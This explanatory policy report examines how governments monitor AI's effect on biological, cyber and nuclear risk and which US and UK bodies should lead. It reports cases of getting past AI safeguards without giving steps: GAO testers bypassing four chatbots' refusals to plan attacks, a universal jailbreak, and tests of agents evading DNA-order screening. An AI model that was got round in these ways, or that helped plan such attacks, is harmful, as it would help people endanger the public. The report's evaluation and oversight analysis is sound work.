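# Monitoring how AI changes biological, cyber and nuclear risk

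## What is being monitored, and why the three domains are taken together

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, answer questions about laboratory work and carry out long tasks with little supervision. These abilities can also help someone prepare a biological attack or break into a computer network. Armed forces that rely on AI in a crisis could misread events and escalate, in the worst case to using nuclear weapons. Governments mostly monitor these dangers separately, through biosecurity and health offices, cyber agencies, and nuclear agencies with their own laboratories and treaties. Monitoring how AI changes the three risks means regularly collecting evidence on what new models can do, who uses them and for what, what harm has resulted and whether defences still work.

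GPT-6.2 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, is an example of a model that matters to all three domains. On 1 December the UK government's AI Security Institute described, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), how the model attacked a simulated company network in which the institute had planted no way in. A day later SecureBio, an independent evaluator, reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model scored far above the median expert on biology. A cyber agency has to ask which real networks are now exposed, and a biosecurity office has to ask whether the model's protections are strong enough given what it knows about biology.

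A nuclear agency has less information to work from. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research), but it has no nuclear category. The agency's staff would have to start from the cyber results and work out whether a model that finds its own route through a company network could do the same in a weapons contractor's network or in a system that supplies information to nuclear command.

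### The basic terms

*Uplift* is how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than with the tools they had before, such as internet search. In an experiment, uplift is p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the share of people with the model who complete a task and p₀ is the share who complete it with search alone. The ratio p₁/p₀ can give a very different impression when p₀ is low. For example, a rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only two percentage points. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* uses a different baseline, describing uplift as help beyond the user's existing knowledge. The same model can look more dangerous against this baseline, because help the user could have found with a search engine or in a textbook also counts as uplift.

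An *indicator* is a quantity or observation tracked over time because it bears on risk. *Leading* indicators change before harm occurs, and test scores are the usual example. *Lagging* indicators count past harm or attempts. They are closer to what officials care about, but they come late. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a think-tank report on AI and global security, adopts the term "evidence dilemma" for this problem. Capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to gather, so officials can err by acting early or by waiting.

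A *threshold* is a value of an indicator, fixed in advance, at which someone must act. Some thresholds are described in words instead of numbers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, under the company's rules, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks, with no need for human direction at every stage. When GPT-6 Astra reached that level in September 2026, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its internal systems and extended its monitoring of the model's actions and reasoning.

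*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model or its users from doing harm. They include refusals by the model, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) and limits on who gets access. A developer can also delay a model's release until its safeguards are ready. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did so on 30 November to strengthen its protections against unauthorized hacking.

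### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about what models can do comes mostly from *capability evaluations*, tests that often run with safeguards reduced or removed. One such test uses Zero Energy, a network simulated by the AI Security Institute. The institute switched off the cyber safeguards, and Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The result shows what the model could do for an attacker who had defeated its safeguards or avoided them by stealing the model.

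Who has access to a model, and who tries to misuse it, is a separate matter, and accounts of access can conflict even for a single release. PYMNTS wrote in *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* that OpenAI had put on open sale capabilities comparable to those it had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. OpenAI says the public version has stricter limits and that cyber functions require separate verification, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN in *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. A monitor therefore needs to know which tier of customer can use which function. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reported the company's statement that it had stopped bad actors from using its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Such statements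 can cover only the misuse the company noticed, so a rising count may mean more abuse or better detection.

One British example of harm that has occurred is from the autumn of 2026, when some online services of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, were down for days after what Engadget called an AI-powered hack. The outage is easy to establish, but to use it as evidence about AI, investigators would also have to find out which model the attackers used, what it did for them, and whether they would have got in without it.

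The remaining kind of evidence is about how well defences work. In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they assigned two platforms at random to a scenario with an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. Safeguards triggered on all four, but the investigators got past them on each in under 12 hours and then built plans that GAO judged largely viable. The tests are good evidence that determined people could bypass the safeguards in place at the time, but weak evidence of uplift, because the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and MeriTalk's account mentions no comparison group working without AI. GAO agreed that the trials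 were too few to compare the platforms.

### Why a capability score is not a measure of risk

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk also depends on what the hazard leads to. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies a model's capability as a hazard. For example, the ability to reason about pathogens is a hazard, the release of an agent is an event, and deaths are the consequence. Medical researchers use the same ability every day without causing a release.

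Security agencies often write the relation as

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

where threat covers the actors, their intentions and their means, vulnerability the weak points they can use, and consequence the damage that follows. A capability score informs part of the first term. The Federation of American Scientists illustrates the rest with polio: vaccination cut both vulnerability and effective threat, and so the overall risk, although the virus still exists.

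A model's safeguards can change greatly while its capability score barely moves, as SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show. SecureBio received several variants with the same underlying model and different safeguards. On a test of practical virology questions, the variants all scored between about 59% and 62%, excluding refused questions. On requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders, an early variant with its classifiers off refused 2.1% of the time, and the replacement that OpenAI supplied after SecureBio's interim report refused every time.

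Scores can also mislead in the other direction. UNIAN notes that Zero Energy was smaller and simpler than a real corporate network, with no cloud services, real users or security team watching for intruders. The test therefore could not show whether the model would have escaped notice. Yet the institute thinks its results understate the models' abilities, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the range was probably better protected than many real company networks.

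The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the formula's terms are not independent, because attackers adapt. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against one network and 10% against another. Average vulnerability is 50%, and an attacker who picks a target blindly succeeds half the time. One who scouts both networks first succeeds 90% of the time. Multiplying averages gives the correct average risk only when the terms do not vary together, and here scouting makes attacks more likely where vulnerability is higher. The federation's shorter briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, lists reconnaissance among the steps of a cyberattack that AI speeds up. Faster scouting raises the risk even if neither network has changed. The formula is therefore much more useful for listing what to ask about than for calculating risk.

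### How the three domains differ

| | Biological | Cyber | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful events | Deliberate attacks are rare; natural outbreaks are common | Attacks happen daily | No use in war since 1945; occasional false alarms and crises |
| Limits besides knowledge | Laboratory skill, materials, equipment | Access to a network, computing power, money | Fissile material and industrial plant; for existing arsenals, command procedures |
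| Secrecy of the evidence | Much open science; sensitive details and intelligence stay closed | Scattered among victims, security firms and governments | Largely classified |
| Speed of defence | Months or years for new vaccines | Often days to write a fix, months to install it everywhere | Years for new systems and treaties; minutes for decisions in a crisis |

A trend in harm can be seen only if harmful events are frequent enough. Cyber incidents are common enough for an agency to compare one quarter with the last. Biological attacks such as the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, are too rare to give a usable rate. Nuclear use is rarer still, with none in 81 years. When an event has not occurred in n years, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit of its yearly probability, at 95% confidence, at about 3/n. The nuclear record is therefore compatible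 with a constant yearly probability of up to roughly 3.7%. AI could double the true probability and the historical record would not show it for decades. Monitors can therefore rely heavily on lagging indicators in cyber, but in the other two domains they depend on leading indicators and near misses.

Physical limits determine how much added knowledge helps an attacker. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that later released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s and still failed to produce an effective biological weapon. A model that could coach such people through failed experiments would remove part of that obstacle. A model could not supply the fissile material needed for a nuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out a bomb. Physical limits matter least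 in cyber, because a model can carry out an attack as well as explain it. A separate nuclear risk involves the nine states that already have nuclear weapons, where AI could distort the information leaders see and affect how long they have to think.

Secrecy limits who can check a judgement. Biologists and security researchers outside government can dispute published test results, but outsiders may have to accept a nuclear finding on trust because US law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment someone creates it.

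Speed is the most misleading of the four rows, because a defence can exist long before people use it. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited two months later, but the worm still disrupted British hospitals. In biology, developing the defence is the slow part. Britain authorized its first COVID-19 vaccine almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast for a vaccine. A six-week warning therefore helps a network administrator who acts on it much more than it helps a vaccine maker.

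### What an agency watching one domain can miss

One link between the domains is that the same company, and often the same layers of software, protect a model against requests about both pathogens and hacking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak (one method that defeats safeguards across many requests) in an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version. The finding concerned cyber safeguards, but a biosecurity office would want it at once to check whether the same method works on biological requests.

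Cyberattacks can also affect the other two domains. *AI Convergence*, by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, lists several routes to nuclear danger: cyberattacks on arsenals, AI in command procedures, better surveillance that makes hidden forces easier to find, and AI-generated disinformation during a crisis. If someone breaks into a network that serves both early-warning satellites and ordinary military traffic, the cyber agency may record a contained intrusion with no data lost, but the same event could look like preparation for a first strike to the nuclear agency of the state that owns the satellites.

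The link between cyber and biological risk is perhaps more immediate. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences, and this software is a barrier against biological attack. SecureBio therefore tests whether AI agents can get around it. Laboratories that hold pathogens also depend on computers for access control, stock records and ventilation, and a cyber agency may not know which of those computers matter most.

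Most of this argument rests on proposed mechanisms. The Future of Life Institute does not estimate how often the routes it describes occur. It also funded *Converging Risks*, so agreement between the two organizations should not count as two independent findings. The strongest evidence for joint monitoring is that a single developer reported both cyber and biological misuse of its services, and that GAO's investigators got past the safeguards on every platform, whichever scenario they had assigned to it.

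### The case for leaving the domains apart

Specialists have a serious argument for monitoring each domain separately. A virologist can tell whether a correct answer from an AI model would save a skilled worker an afternoon or remove the obstacle that usually ends a project. A network defender cannot tell this from the same score, and a virologist is no better at judging an intrusion. Secrecy could also slow a joint group. If the group handles nuclear intelligence, all its members may need clearance, and review could take up two of the three days in which a cyber warning is useful. Cyber incidents also happen daily, so they could easily take up the agenda of a group that must also watch for events that may never happen.

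A common scale also has problems. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies set one series of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It models them on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. With published levels, a company would know which safeguards it must provide. But specialists developed the nuclear and biosafety scales separately, for different purposes, and numbered them in opposite directions. Category 1 is the most dangerous kind of nuclear facility, while biosafety level 1 is for the least dangerous microbes.

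OpenAI's ratings are similarly hard to compare across fields. The company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Each label refers to a capability threshold within its own field, and neither is an estimate of expected deaths. The higher cyber rating therefore doesn't show that the cyber danger is greater, though a minister could easily read it that way.

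These objections are stronger against a single score than against shared evidence. Test access and reports of safeguard failures and misuse all come from the same few developers, so three agencies that ask for them separately will each get incomplete information. Judging what a given capability means for an outbreak, a power grid or a missile crisis is a different task, and specialists in each domain have a strong claim to do it themselves. A workable arrangement would be to collect the evidence about models once, pass it quickly to all three groups, and have each group write its own judgement before anyone combines them.

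## Choosing a lead agency: the United States

If a government wants to collect evidence about models once and pass it to biological, cyber and nuclear specialists, one agency has to take the lead. It must get models from developers, bring in people who can test them and send the findings to those who need them. The United States has tried three kinds of lead in two years. A civilian institute took on the job in 2024. In June 2026 President Trump gave the main role in cyber testing to an intelligence agency, and in October he created a task force that reports to him. He did not abolish the earlier arrangements, so all three now coexist.

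### The TRAINS Taskforce

In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set up an interagency group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members. The Defense Department took part through its chief AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. The Energy Department took part through ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the health department through the National Institutes of Health.

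The group's founding remit covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. No later American arrangement has a remit that names biological, cyber and nuclear risk together. Members were to develop new tests, run exercises in which experts try to make a model behave harmfully, and write joint risk assessments. The institute chaired the group, and each agency contributed its own specialists and equipment.

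A list of members does not show how much specialist knowledge went into the tests. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's two representatives were an applied research psychologist and the leader of its generative AI work (PNNL, 2024). Both are reasonable choices for testing AI, but neither has the job title of a weapons or pathogen specialist. Health agencies were also thinly represented on the first list. It included the National Institutes of Health, which funds and conducts medical research, but no agency that responds to outbreaks.

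In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued to chair TRAINS. By May 2026 TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies, although NIST did not name the newcomers. That month CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, developers often gave CAISI models with reduced safeguards or none, specialists from across government could join the testing through TRAINS, and some of the work could take place in classified settings.

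CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That total does not show how many tests covered each domain or whether any of them changed a release. Nuclear risk may have made up a small share. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, NIST said the tests under the new agreements would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

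### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

While CAISI was signing these agreements, other parts of the government were competing for the work. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April, and officials were deciding how to respond. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI that federal, state and local governments use. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models. Defense One (2026) reported that Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, told a conference it would be "insane" not to give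 the NSA the most capable hacking tools. His argument supports giving the agency access to models, which it could have without leading the testing.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 2, on defending networks, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm those found and decide which fixes should go out first. It could become a valuable source for anyone monitoring cyber risk, because it would produce a running record of flaws in real software.

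Section 3(a) of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, is only one of the parties these agencies must consult. The director of the NSA determines the threshold after consulting a second list of officials, which includes the national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon, but not NIST. The order is less clear about who then applies the threshold to a particular model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* interprets the order as giving the NSA's director that role too.

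Section 3(b) sets up a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether a model still in development meets the designation. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose them. The period ends when those partners receive the model, so the public release may come much later. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

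Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, disputes the word "voluntary". In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he argued that a company that declines to hand over its model can still be given the label. The NSA applies the label using a classified test that the company can neither see nor contest. The order's text largely supports his argument, because officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and Section 5 states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government.

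Under Section 3(c), Section 3 cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of new models. This limit applies only to Section 3, and the government has other powers over AI companies. Within weeks, the administration had placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, through the Commerce Department. Section 4 of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

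The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A new model that is excellent at finding software flaws would probably become a covered frontier model, and its developer could offer it to the government for 30 days. A model that is excellent at biology but mediocre at finding software flaws would not qualify, however much it could help someone misuse a pathogen, and a biosecurity office would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements to see it before release. The order also does not require anyone to pass the cyber results to health or nuclear agencies, even though a model's hacking ability affects the security of laboratories and weapons contractors.

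The testing programme has another gap. In August the White House told major developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose inner settings anyone can download and alter. On the same day National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Officials can still download and test an open-weight model after its release, but by then the developer can no longer withdraw every copy, so testing before release would be most useful for these models.

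### The order to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The article, also available from the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the halt would apply while officials implemented the order, and that CAISI would keep testing internally. The White House had also made CAISI take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

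Some officials saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over testing. Others complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She gave no specific reason for the silence. One possible reason is that attackers could learn from a report on a model's hacking skill which model to look for. That would justify withholding some details but is a weak reason to withhold every result, especially as developers advertise their models' cyber scores themselves.

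Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to protect critical systems, but wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, with CAISI free to publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers improve their tests, and that CAISI had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's products through its reports on Chinese models. In May, CAISI had published an evaluation of one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, that put it about eight months behind the leading models.

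Publication resumed in part within weeks. On 17 July NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that seemed harder to manipulate than others from China. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that another Chinese model performed well below the most recent leading models on cyber tests. Both reports help readers compare China with the United States, but a hospital or power company could not learn from them what the newest American models, then the strongest available, can do.

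The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), dated 8 November, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. The centre still puts its name to other kinds of document. In October it issued incident guidance with the NSA, and FedScoop has since reported on a benchmark that the company Scale published through a partnership with the centre. Neither is a government finding about a particular American model.

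Outsiders have also failed to get key documents on the new voluntary testing framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but Cairncross's office later declined to produce the documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A developer may know the terms on which it hands over a model, but other agencies and allied governments have little public material for judging the tests.

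### The NSA as tester and customer

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry event in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He said the agency was talking extensively with developers but did not name them. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model on the company's own service, running a version inside a government network, or receiving one to test the security of classified networks. To give early warning, a monitor needs a model before its release, and Kosiba did not disclose whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased one. It is also unclear from his remarks whether the voluntary programme was fully operating or whether any company had submitted a model through it.

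The NSA is strong in cyber. Its staff break into foreign networks and defend American ones, so they can judge whether an attack that works in a test would work against a competent opponent. They can also compare a model with secret tools that CAISI's staff may never see. Biology and nuclear weapons design are outside the NSA's main work, and the order does not direct it to test models in either area.

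The NSA also uses the models it would assess. Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the agency was trying out Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This use should make the agency's tests more realistic. It also gives the agency a reason to keep some of what it learns secret, because it can no longer exploit a flaw once it has reported it to the software's maker. No evidence has emerged that this has distorted an assessment, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it had.

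Disputes can also disrupt access to models when a government is both customer and examiner. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute over export controls. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not relax limits on some military uses of its models. The NSA obtained exceptions and continued working with the company. A smaller agency might not have obtained them, which would have left a gap in its test record for reasons unrelated to safety.

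The NSA unit formerly called the AI Security Center does much of the technical work. In May, The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* reported that the unit would supply most of the expertise for a military task force on putting commercial models onto highly classified networks, so its staff help to deploy AI as well as study its dangers. On 29 September, Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents. The NSA therefore now calls the unit the Super Intelligence Security Center, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NSA (2026) used both names on 20 October when it announced the joint guidance, which offers ten practices for handling control incidents during training and testing.

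### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton leads it, and as director of national intelligence he also oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four is from the health, energy or commerce departments.

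The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. The force must also review how companies and agencies report AI-related breaches, and whether the government could respond better with its existing powers. It is also tasked with dealing with outside groups. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes the president's list of these groups, which includes consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. These accounts of the charter don't mention biological or nuclear risk.

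Alongside the force's work, Trump has commissioned a study of AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In the statement reported by the Associated Press, the White House did not say whether the study will cover nuclear risk. The council may still produce a good study, but one of its members is David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. In June he was among the White House advisers who warned that overzealous testing, whichever agency ran it, could slow the release of new models.

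The task force also has to decide how much to leave to industry. Days before the announcement, the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects Clayton to let the companies form a self-regulatory organization, a body through which an industry writes and enforces its own rules. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), he compares such an organization to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which Clayton oversaw when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

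Nguyen does not trust the companies to choose the measures alone. He thinks they would probably test whether AI can improve itself, how capable it is in cyber, biology and chemistry, and how well people can control it. He proposes that a national laboratory such as Sandia, or a federally funded research centre, connect the companies with the national security agencies. The Energy Department's laboratories already belong to TRAINS, so this would duplicate part of an arrangement the government has had since 2024. Sandia also works on nuclear weapons, which would help with nuclear risk, a subject missing from the companies' likely tests.

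### Which kind of body should lead

The American arrangements can be set against five requirements for a lead agency.

| | Technical institute (CAISSI) | Intelligence agency (NSA) | White House body (the force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary framework, plus its own use as a customer | Depends on agencies and companies |
| Expertise | Testing AI; other fields through TRAINS | Hacking and network defence | Coordination, law and policy |
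| Independence | Formally a civilian body, but open to political pressure | Uses the models it assesses | Answers to the president |
| Openness | Published reports until June 2026, few since | Classified benchmark | Its report is due in February 2027 |
| Staying power | No law of its own; two new names since 2025 | Permanent agency, but its new role rests on an order | Lasts as long as the president wants it |

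Breadth of expertise should count most in choosing an agency to lead monitoring of all three domains. An agency with only cyber specialists could lead very good cyber monitoring but miss a dangerous change in biology. CAISSI has few people of its own, but it chairs a group that can draw on the Energy Department's laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and the NSA. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Clayton's background is in corporate law, financial regulation and prosecution, with some work on cybersecurity. That may suit someone who has to settle disputes between agencies, but it would not help him judge a virology test.

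The case against CAISI is that people with power can ignore its findings, and influencing decisions is an important part of a monitor's job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes what happened when the administration imposed the export controls on Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. Yet the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the evaluations seem to have had little effect on it.

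Moving the centre closer to the White House might solve this. The Associated Press, citing two former officials, reports that the administration recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. The critics have better evidence so far, because the White House has already halted publication and removed a director. It is reasonable to hope that the centre will gain influence, but no decision yet shows that it has.

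Turnover has also weakened the centre, because developers share unreleased models and sensitive details with people they trust, and each new director has to earn that trust. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for four days in April before the White House forced him out. Fall replaced him and resigned after three months, and SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

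Money is the easier problem to measure. CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a two-year loan. Transformer put its British counterpart's funding at almost six times that. The Associated Press gives a ratio of about eight because it counts only the $10 million, so both accounts imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that CAISI has the right focus but too little capacity. As a developer, OpenAI has an interest in who examines it, but it had also asked for a stronger, better-equipped CAISI.

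Congress could strengthen the institute. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million, which is more than the British institute receives, and put CAISI in charge of licensing the organizations that audit AI companies. As of July, the first bill was in a House committee and nobody had introduced the second. Some legislators have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, which has nuclear expertise and large computers. That would help with nuclear risk, which American testing has covered least, but biosecurity specialists might end up in a department with other priorities.

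A legal mandate would make it harder for a president to close or redirect the centre, but would not by itself make companies hand over models. Access is voluntary under all three designs. AP quotes Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asking what role government testing has if companies also run or hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government can compare rival companies' models under the same conditions and use intelligence that private evaluators are not allowed to see. For this, it needs a test date that does not depend on each developer's goodwill, which neither the order nor the CAISI agreements guarantee.

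On this evidence, a technical institute is the best choice to lead if it has a basis in law, a secure budget and the right to publish at least a summary of every evaluation. The NSA should run the secret cyber tests and give the institute results that biological and nuclear specialists can use, even where the NSA has to withhold the method. A White House body should decide how to respond to a finding, because export controls or a national warning need political authority. It should not be able to edit the finding, but if it disagrees, it can publish its reasons or record them in a classified annex.

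This division of work depends on the civilian lead seeing enough secret evidence to do its job. That is feasible, because CAISI's agreements allowed for classified testing and the NSA belonged to TRAINS from the start. The arrangement would be failing if the NSA designated a covered frontier model and the biological and nuclear specialists learned of it from the press, or if the institute's public reports continued to cover only foreign models. An outsider could quickly check what the reports cover. To find out whether the specialists were told, Congress would have to ask the agencies when each received the result.

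## Monitoring bodies outside the United States and what their mandates cover

Britain's AI Security Institute regularly tests unreleased American models, but no law entitles it to access them. The European Union's AI Office can demand information and impose fines, but has few staff to evaluate models. The international bodies that deal with nuclear material, disease and biological weapons have no right to see a model. An agency that wants to use any of these bodies' findings needs to know what the body is allowed to see, which domains it covers, and who receives its results.

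### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023 within its science department. The institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. Its *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk, none of them nuclear: cyber misuse, dual-use science (scientific abilities that can serve medicine or weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and the resilience of society. When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* named chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks among its concerns.

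On cyber risk, the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre to choose attack scenarios that could cause serious harm. For each scenario, the institute works out which abilities a model would need and how much expertise the attacker would still have to supply, then builds tests for those abilities. Starting with scenarios makes it easier to say what a score means for a hospital or a power company than starting with whatever is easy to measure. The centre also collects reports of cyberattacks. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* records 1,831 in a year, 80 of which the centre judged nationally significant.

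The institute's defence partner is the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whose Porton Down site does much of Britain's research on protection against chemical and biological weapons. The research agenda describes the cyber work at length but leaves out the details of dual-use science. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents outsiders from telling how much the laboratory's specialists shape the biological tests.

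Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of only a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

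That access looked less secure a month later, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, an American official describes this as the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organizations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice in a month.

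The institute kept some access to new models. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. In October Narayan announced that it was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

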